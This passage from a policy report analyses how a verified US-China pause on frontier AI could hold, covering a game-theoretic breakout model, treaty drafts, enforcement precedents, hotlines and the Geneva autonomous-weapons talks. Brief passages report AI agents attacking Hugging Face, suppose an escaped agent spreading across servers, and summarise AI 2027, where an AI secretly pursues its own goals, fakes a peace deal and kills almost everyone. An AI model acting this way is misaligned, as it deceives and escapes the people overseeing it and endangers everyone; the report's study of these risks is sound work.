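Suppose the gap is six months of progress and diffusion at first supplies four-fifths of the follower's speed. Then G = 6, a = 0.2 and δ = 0.133, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

Gan's full version lets research speed up as AI improves, and it also gives 12 months. Gan chose the settings to match a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so this isn't an independent result. The settings imply that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured.

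### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that breaks out after two years starts with the same AI as before but 16 times the computing power. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so the follower's own research runs only four times as fast. Diffusion doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls by about half, from 12 months to 5.74, rather than by three-quarters.

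Because both countries' best models are frozen, an observer comparing them would see no change, and a fixed inspection standard can become useless without anyone noticing. A promise to detect any breakout within a year is just good enough at the start. But a follower that breaks out in month 12 needs only 8.61 months, so inspectors who detected it after ten months would meet the standard but be too late.

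### When monitoring is worth its cost

Each country compares four outcomes. Gan calculates the value of each outcome from the country's chance of survival, its share of control over the strongest AI, and its costs. Gan assumes the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances, and 40% if both advance.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time (B) | 3.2 |
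| Both keep the agreement (C) | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These values make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, so they would put B below C. Monitoring would then only have to reassure the two countries, which is much easier.

Monitoring intensity, m, is the average rate per month at which inspectors would uncover an ongoing breakout. If the response window is w months, they catch a breakout in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). When they do, the other country resumes development, and the cheating country gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2.

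Deterring a breakout requires m to be at least ξ/w, where ξ measures how tempting cheating is:

ξ = ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]

Each country also has to pay for the monitoring, at a cost of η per unit. It will sign only if the bill is no larger than C − R, its gain from cooperating rather than racing. For two countries with the same values and windows, an agreement is possible if:

ηξ/w ≤ C − R

The monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country gains from the agreement. If the countries differ, the larger value of ξ/w must not exceed the smaller value of (C − R)/η.

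Gan sets η at 27. With a gain of 1.5 and ξ of 0.383, the shortest workable window, which Gan calls the critical window, is 27 × 0.383 ÷ 1.5 = 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth a gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

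The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but neither country would think the inspections worth the money.

In this model, only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough, at the start, to make cheating unattractive. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so few defence ministries would feel safe relying on deterrence alone. Cutting that success rate to 10% would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

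### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

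Joint safety research works by making the agreement more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk during a compliant 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the game's 10% risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting and each country is willing to pay slightly more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The gain disappears if checking compliance with the research term adds more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

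Closely matched rivals are harder to keep in an agreement. A follower with the leader's compute relies on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. If it is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months rather than 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between such rivals could start only if monitoring became much cheaper. If the two countries are exactly level, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. The agreement can then hold until month 12.4 if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but it can't start if six months is enough.

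A longer lead gives the leader more time to respond to a violation, but it may also make the follower keener to cheat. If the leader expects to end up with 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement holds only until month 2.9. Gan's model doesn't link the two effects, so it can't show which would be larger, or whether the leader would benefit from getting further ahead before it negotiates.

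### How far to trust the figures

These results come from one working paper, and most of its inputs are assumptions. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also invented, and it has one of the largest effects on when the agreement ends. The paper gives less attention to the leader's own chance to cheat. Gan fixes the time for responding to that cheating at 12 months, but if it shrank too, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

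The game that produces the 18.9 months uses the much milder risks given above. The underlying model of AI development instead assumes that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, another figure from the AI Futures Project. When Gan puts the scenario's own risks into the game, the agreement looks weaker. At the start, a race would be so dangerous that a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join in, so its threat to restart isn't believable. By month 6.1, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

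Lowering the 75% to 25% ends the agreement by month 0.1. The threat is believable from the first day, but cooperation prevents too little harm to justify the cost of monitoring. The example with 18.9 months therefore falls in a fairly favorable middle range, where a race is dangerous enough that both sides want to avoid it but not so dangerous that the threat to start one isn't believable.

Gan also counts the follower passing the leader's frozen AI as a strategic defeat. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out immediately does pass it, but a leader that restarts after the full 36 months still reaches the final milestone first. How soon the follower passes the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is worth having, for instance because its holder could use it to disable the rival's data centres.

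Even if an agreement meets every condition, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. The model can show that an agreement is possible, but it gives no reason to expect one.

The claim that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates because it depends only on a follower being able to do some research of its own and having a growing supply of compute.

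### If compute stops growing

A freeze on the number of chips would hold Gan's breakout time constant, so a breakout in month 30 would take as long as one in month 1.

Proposals to limit compute go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft under which nobody would create human-level AI until the world was confident of controlling it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations without capping the number of AI chips, which factories could keep making as long as the chips went to monitored sites.

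MIRI's draft would leave the world's AI chips and the factories that make them in place. Scher and colleagues considered destroying both, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the longer warning wasn't clearly worth losing today's AI services. That choice is reasonable for a pause of a year or two, but harder to defend for one that might last decades.

Freezing the number of chips wouldn't be enough if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. That is roughly equivalent to doubling the number of chips every seven and a half months, nearly as fast as the growth Gan assumes. Their draft agreement therefore restricts research too, although they admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could do some kinds of research unnoticed.

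Compute growth may also slow by itself. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts this because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want returns before paying for the next one. Slower growth would help an agreement hold, though the total supply of chips might not slow as much as the largest projects do.

### If transparency itself is dangerous

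Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. It leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors learn how to attack what they inspect. One way to include this danger is to add the lost security to the monitoring cost, η. In the example η is 27, and the agreement can't start if η exceeds 47, so the two countries would never sign if the security risk raised the cost of monitoring by three-quarters.

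The true effect could be worse, because a country that steals its rival's secrets during inspections also gains more from a breakout. Inspection methods that reveal less would therefore prolong an agreement as much as cheaper ones would. This is a strong argument for funding less revealing methods before negotiations begin.

### Resuming development

The simplest response to a violation is to resume development. A government can do this without allies, and its rival has reason to believe it will. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) explains why Iklé doubted that such "restorative" measures would deter anyone. A violator who is caught is no worse off than if the agreement had never existed, and one who isn't caught gains an advantage.

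In Gan's numbers, a cheat's value falls from 2.5 to 1.0 when it is caught, because it loses an agreement worth having. Further punishment would still help a lot. If it cut the cheat's value from 1.0 to 0, a 22% chance of timely detection would be enough to deter cheating, and the agreement would hold until about month 30. But Iklé warned that punishing a violator also requires sacrifice from the injured side, which has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

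### Sanctions and the case of North Korea

MIRI's draft agreement is meant to speed up the decision to punish a violation. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If a governing council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

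The draft agreement's weak point is its council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft accounts for this by letting both countries run their own verification and act on credible evidence. Enforcement against either of these two states, which matter most, would therefore depend mainly on what the other was willing to do.

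North Korea shows that countries can fail to stop a violator even when they have a long time to respond. In 1992 international inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The United States considered bombing its reactor in 1994, but a war could have devastated Seoul. The United States threatened sanctions and negotiated instead, and North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and new reactors. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important part in securing the agreement. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

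The freeze delayed the program by about eight years, and a delay that long would be an enormous success in AI. But other governments had 14 years between the first warning and the test and still failed to stop it, and in Gan's model they would have less than one year.

Sanctions also need support from other states that care about the violation. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's, because neither group felt threatened. Superintelligence might threaten everyone, but a government that doesn't believe this will be as reluctant to give up trade with China or America over a violation as over any distant dispute.

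### Denying or disabling chips

MIRI's draft agreement would deny AI chips and chipmaking machines to any state outside it. That might stop a small country with no chip factories. It would work slowly against a large one, because a breakout lasting less than a year would run mostly on chips the country already had. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to its catch-up time. Halving diffusion from the leader adds 2.9 months, so guarding the leader's secrets would delay the follower more than withholding chips would.

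Switching off the chips would be much faster. The draft allows for features that would let the council disable them remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. Current chips probably aren't secure enough for this. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any use of such a tool, to guard against abuse such as a country shutting down its rival's data centres on a pretext. But if the violator is one of the parties whose approval is needed, it can refuse.

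### Force

As a last resort, the draft would let states sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware used for a superintelligence project. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues point to Iraq and Iran as precedents. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed inspectors. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and less than a year later the United States was at war with Iran. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The United States and China do, so a promise not to retaliate would be worth very little if data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia were bombed.

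The same problem arises if a superpower leaves openly. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its AI chips. A government leaving in order to race would have a strong incentive to keep them, and after the first months of a pause it could catch up before the notice period ended.

The most believable threat against a violation by Washington or Beijing is therefore to resume development. To make it work, each would have to keep researchers and data centres ready to restart within weeks, but this would also leave each ready to attempt a breakout itself.

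## Norms, hotlines and talks without inspections

The United States and China have made several promises to each other about AI, all without inspections or penalties. Such promises can still be useful, as some of the most useful agreements of the Cold War had neither. They are also easier to reach than a treaty because neither country has to let its rival inspect its data centres.

### How an unverified rule can work

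A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, written or unwritten. The simplest reason to follow one is self-interest. Drivers keep to the agreed side of the road even when no police are watching, because anyone who doesn't will probably crash. Similarly, no leader has much to gain from letting software decide whether to start a nuclear war. But a norm that suits everyone does little to change how governments act, since they would mostly have done the same without it.

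A promise might achieve more in a trust dilemma, but the game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1990 why it may not be enough even there. In Katzke and Futerman's version of the dilemma, a state that races is still better off if its rival holds back, so a state that has secretly decided to race will also promise restraint. Promises are more convincing when the state making them also gives something up, for example by cancelling a weapon.

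Reputation is another reason to comply, but only if others would notice a violation. A nuclear attack would be obvious, but people outside an army cannot see whether an officer or a program chose a target.

Countries can also write a promise into national law, which officials have to follow even if no other country is monitoring them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out such a decision. Congress had drafted the text before the two presidents met, so their pledge didn't cause it, but a president who wanted to break the pledge would now also face resistance at home. China has no independent legislature or courts that could hold its leaders to the pledge.

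Finally, rules make unusual behaviour easier to spot. If ships normally keep their distance, a captain will take notice when one comes close. The defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026) argues that voluntary measures are unlikely to deter aggression, but that departures from agreed behaviour could give early warning of it.

### The nuclear taboo and its critics

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, though no inspectors have enforced this restraint. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that deterrence can't fully explain it, because the United States also held back against enemies that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. She examines the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that a taboo was discouraging the use of nuclear weapons, and he wanted to remove it. Tannenwald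 argues that by 1991 American leaders found using them against Iraq almost unthinkable.

Deterrence and military practicality could also explain, without a taboo, why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf. An American nuclear attack on North Korea or North Vietnam might have brought in their allies, the Soviet Union or China. Nuclear weapons were also often poorly suited to the military task. A study of nuclear options that General Colin Powell ordered during the Gulf War found that seriously damaging one Iraqi armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of them.

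Surveys also suggest that ordinary Americans don't feel very bound by the nuclear taboo. In a 2013 experiment, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how to destroy a terrorist nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

The 1925 ban on using poison gas in war had no inspectors. Italy ratified it but used gas in 1935 against Ethiopia, which couldn't reply in kind. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War and didn't use them on each other's troops. This pattern looks much more like deterrence than like a norm. The nuclear record is better evidence that norms matter, since several nuclear powers have lost or abandoned wars against countries without the bomb rather than use it, and fear of condemnation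 probably contributed to that restraint. On the fairest reading, the taboo made nuclear use more politically damaging but was never tested in a case where using the bomb would have been both safe and clearly effective.

A norm on military AI would be tested every day, because the technology is useful and violations are usually invisible. It would also lack a clear line like the one between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons, because human involvement comes in degrees. The Guardian has cited reports that the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). One officer checking them all would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, while fifty officers sharing the work would have three minutes for each decision. These are very different kinds of control, but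 an army could describe either as keeping a human involved.

### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore set up a direct link in 1963. They used teleprinters rather than telephones, partly because written messages are harder to misunderstand.

The hotline's best-documented success was during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the United States sent carrier aircraft to the scene. Soviet commanders could easily have mistaken them for an attack on Egypt, a Soviet partner. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and the incident did not escalate.

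But two days later the Soviet premier used the same hotline to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing, and Johnson moved a fleet towards Syria. Washington and Moscow also used the hotline during the 1973 war, as War on the Rocks notes, but the United States still raised its nuclear alert level. A hotline makes it easier to explain an ambiguous act, but also to deliver a threat. Nobody knows whether the *Liberty* flight would have caused a clash without the hotline, so the evidence for its value is a few plausible cases rather than a measured effect.

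The hotline did last. It led to a 1987 agreement to open centres in both capitals for exchanging notifications, and in 2013 the two countries extended the centres' work to computer incidents. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

The record between the United States and China is worse. The two countries have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence link since 2008, but China has tended to stop answering when relations are bad. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing seems to treat contact as a reward for good behaviour, while Washington wants it most when relations are worst, and a new channel for AI won't remove that difference.

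### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, each navy promised to keep clear of ships in formation, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks on the other's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

*A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (Lynn-Jones, 1985) reports that American officials counted more than 100 potentially dangerous incidents a year with the Soviet navy in the late 1960s, and about 40 in the year to June 1983. Better relations might explain a fall in the mid-1970s, but relations were terrible by 1983, so the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement probably contributed. However, the figures come from the US Navy, which liked the agreement. The agreement also didn't prevent deliberate confrontation. In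 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed.

The agreement needed no inspectors because each crew could see what the other ship was doing. It also suited both navies, since neither wanted to lose a ship by accident. Similar rules work less well when one side gains from dangerous behaviour. China and the United States agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. In October 2023, the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. If China is using the danger of these intercepts to push American aircraft away from its coast, it has little reason to follow rules for avoiding accidents.

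### Applying the same methods to AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out a range of confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021). Their basic worry is that a captain can follow an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but an autonomous ship follows its programming. If its designers didn't foresee the situation, it may do something no commander wanted, and the other side won't know it was unintended.

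The main proposals have different weak points:

| Measure | How it might help | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between officers or academics | Both sides learn what the other means by terms such as "human control" | Easy to cancel |
| Openness about how armed forces test AI | Each side worries less that the other is fielding untested systems | Details can expose weaknesses |
| An incidents agreement for autonomous vehicles | Agreed behaviour makes encounters more predictable | A state can blame deliberate aggression on software |
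| Markings on autonomous vehicles | Crews know when they are dealing with a machine | Markings can be false, and help an enemy pick targets |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Fewer encounters where tensions are high | States most want to patrol disputed areas |
| Human control of nuclear launches, and no uncrewed nuclear platforms | Removes the most dangerous uses | Outsiders can't check launch software |

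An incidents agreement looks the most promising, because each side can see most of the other's violations. If an uncrewed boat comes within 50 metres of a destroyer when the limit is 500, the destroyer's crew can see the violation without inspecting the boat's code. The agreement would have to make the owner responsible for what the boat did, whatever the cause. Otherwise each side could use machines for actions it wouldn't order sailors to take, and then blame a software bug.

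War on the Rocks finds some grounds for optimism in the Cold War record but also sees limits particular to AI. One is that a government may not know about a frontier AI incident that begins inside a company, whereas a navy knows which ships it owns. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took about a week to work out that the agents were its own. During that week, the White House would have had nothing to report over a hotline.

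Secrecy is another obstacle, because a useful warning might have to explain what an escaped system can do and which flaws it exploits, and a rival's hackers would want that information. AI incidents can also develop in minutes, while a message between governments has to pass through several offices before anyone with authority reads it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Before official talks began, American and Chinese experts spent several years discussing AI and security unofficially, and reached a common understanding that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They also saw a need for a shared glossary, since two governments can sign the same text but interpret it differently. Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue in November 2023, and officials met in May 2024.

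The 2024 nuclear pledge was the first result at the presidential level. It is a sensible rule, but neither country is known to have planned to do otherwise. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the use of AI in early warning or in the intelligence that a leader reads before deciding.

Official AI talks then stopped for two years. Xi and Trump agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a separate channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. China said in its statement that the countries could continue their dialogue and that AI must stay under human control.

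Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement did not specify which incidents either side would report or what the notifications would contain. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He thought both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold and provide technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

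Triolo's lower threshold would keep the channel busy and give the two sides practice in using it. Under Chan's, the channel might go unused for years, and people who have never used it may not trust it when they need it. Starting with the lower threshold seems better, provided the notifications reveal little.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there and discussed AI, but by late November there were no public reports that the dialogue had held a formal session or that the incident channel had started operating. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

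After the trip, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported. Later in the interview, he described an agreement that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

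The first promise, taken literally, would forbid the automatic guns that American warships have carried since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. The second would forbid almost nothing. No army is close to launching an invasion without a human decision, and the promise would still let an AI system choose every target once the operation had begun.

No written statement from the summit mentions the agreement, as VOA noted, so Bessent is the only source for its wording. American delegates at a UN conference that week said only that the leaders had discussed human control, according to Bot Mutiny. Treating the understanding as a settled commitment would be a mistake. A short written text listing the decisions it covers would be much more useful, because officers could train to follow it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure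 could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The only statement Trump, Xi and Putin put in writing in Shenzhen was that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev used almost the same words in 1985. The 1985 statement helped because the two leaders followed it with a treaty and inspections. Trump, Xi and Putin have not yet offered either.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

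The widest negotiations about military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group has a working description of an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that not all such weapons use AI, and that a drone controlled by a pilot throughout is not an autonomous weapon.

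The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Governments that oppose a new treaty often say these laws are enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that a commander can't make these judgments about a weapon whose effects are unpredictable. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

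The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and finished before dawn on the 21st. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the drafts is specific, and other reports support what he says about the outcome.

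| Stage | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument |

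The final mandate gives an expert group two years to work out an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The new mandate is a small improvement on the old one, under which the experts had worked since 2023 on "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (CCW, 2025). They can now write the instrument itself, but its legal nature is still undecided.

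#### Who wanted a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 supporters halfway through the week. The month before, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. Some of those states may want a non-binding instrument, and many don't belong to the convention, so the vote doesn't show that all 163 support a treaty in Geneva.

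Most accounts of the conference name Russia as an opponent. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately wasting time, whereas the American delegates sought a text everyone could accept. But the Swiss broadcaster RTS listed both countries as opponents of binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In the General Assembly, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a December 2024 resolution for further talks on autonomous weapons, and the United States joined the opponents in 2025.

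The positions of France and Germany are less clear. The Guardian listed them among the countries that resisted binding law. But on 22 October they had joined about 50 states in asking for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Both reports may be right, since a government can support negotiations and still hope for a weak result. The October statement, which Britain didn't join, is better evidence of what France and Germany formally supported.

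China was willing to accept a new protocol, but its official papers show that the protocol might restrict it very little. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable weapons as combining several features, including being impossible to stop after launch. Hardly any army wants such a weapon, so a treaty on those terms would leave China free to build nearly everything it is likely to want.

The American position is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that in September, American and Russian delegates had removed from the experts' draft a requirement for humans to check targets identified by AI before a strike. Washington may prefer a loose understanding between presidents to a rule that lawyers can apply to individual strikes. If so, the Shenzhen agreement probably won't change how American forces choose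 targets.

#### A treaty without the main military powers

Campaigners now want to negotiate in a forum where Russia can't block them. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines set a precedent when they left the CCW process in the 1990s and finished their own treaty in 1997. The United States never joined, but it almost completely stopped using such mines for decades, which suggests that a norm can influence countries that reject the treaty.

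That norm weakened when governments became frightened. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the treaty because they feared Russia. Autonomous drones will also probably matter much more to great powers than mines do. A separate treaty could still shape what most countries buy and what arms companies can sell them, but it would least influence the armies most likely to fight each other.

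### The REAIM summits

Countries can also agree on good practice without making it law. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, according to Reuters. It affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command, testing, training and the sharing of information about national oversight. The United States and China declined to sign. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024.

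The declaration may still be useful to armed forces that are buying their first AI systems and have no rules of their own. But the fall in support shows how fragile a voluntary norm is. The American government changed its mind about international rules and left without penalty, even though no change in the technology between 2024 and 2026 had made testing less sensible.

### Accidental war, loss of control and domination

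In Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, Melanie Sisson separates measures that make AI crises less likely from those that limit the damage once a crisis begins. Rules on human control belong to the first group and hotlines mostly to the second. Nobody can say how much either would reduce the risk. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao quotes Sisson's observation that there is no accepted way to estimate the likelihood of an AI-powered military crisis.

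These measures have the best chance of preventing an accidental war, since both sides want to avoid one. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship because of a software error, a quick and believable explanation could be very important. A hotline is less useful when a government is confident but wrong. American officers planning to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 believed their intelligence, so they had no reason to call Beijing. An agreed practice of checking first would have helped more than a better hotline.

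Hotlines and talks are less useful against a deliberate attack by a state that expects to fall hopelessly behind, because such an attack does not result from a misunderstanding. A hotline might let the state's rival offer a last-minute concession, but without verification neither side could rely on the deal. Friendly talks could even help the attacker by making its rival less watchful.

These agreements would help only partly with loss of control. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and spread to Chinese servers, an early warning could help China shut it down and would make China less likely to blame the US government. This is probably the best use of the new incident channel, but it assumes that people can still stop the system. The agreements wouldn't prevent a company from building a system too capable to be stopped, and a rule about humans approving military strikes doesn't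 apply to a model still in training.

These measures do not address the risk of lasting domination. A country could keep all these promises, answer every hotline call and still build an AI that let it dictate terms to everyone else. Bessent said that the understanding on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips four days before he described the understanding.

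## Scenarios of rivalry, dominance and cooperation compared

Two states can have a hotline, inspections and alliances at the same time, and each can change how well the others work. Researchers have explored such combinations by writing scenarios and by asking people to act them out. A good scenario can reveal a step that an argument skipped, but it is poor evidence of how likely its ending is, because its writers decide what happens.

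### Who leads and what goes wrong

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely read of these stories. An American company uses AI to speed up its research and stays a few months ahead of a Chinese project, which has stolen one of the company's models. Researchers then find signs that the company's newest AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. The news leaks, and a small committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using the system. The story splits into two endings at this decision.

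The two endings compare rivalry with dominance. In the race ending, the committee carries on. The AI builds a successor loyal to itself, makes a sham peace deal with its Chinese counterpart and later kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, engineers go back to models whose reasoning they can read, and the government gives the leading company its competitors' computing power. The new AI stays obedient, and a small American group ends up in control of the world. This ending involves little cooperation, because the United States slows down alone, and when a treaty finally comes, China's own AI betrays China.

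*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five futures for 2030, which about 30 officials, researchers and company representatives discussed in Ottawa in March 2025. In the two milder futures, AI progress stalls or stops just short of AGI. In the other three, rivals build superintelligence at the same time, one state or company builds it alone, or a developer loses control of it. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), by Barry Pavel and colleagues at RAND, describes eight more futures, which differ mainly in how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it.

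The table also includes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The three superintelligence rows come from the Ottawa workshop.

| Scenario | Who leads | What rivals know | What starts the crisis | Which safeguard acts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | An American company, by a few months | A lot, through spying | Signs that the newest AI is disloyal | A committee, which votes to carry on | AI kills almost everyone |
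| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The same company | A lot, through spying | Signs that the newest AI is disloyal | A committee, which votes to slow down | A small American group controls the world |
| Plan A | The United States, in computing power only | Where nearly all chips are, and how companies train frontier AI | Alarm at the speed of progress | Inspections, pauses and data centres that rivals can destroy | Controlled superintelligence in 2040 |
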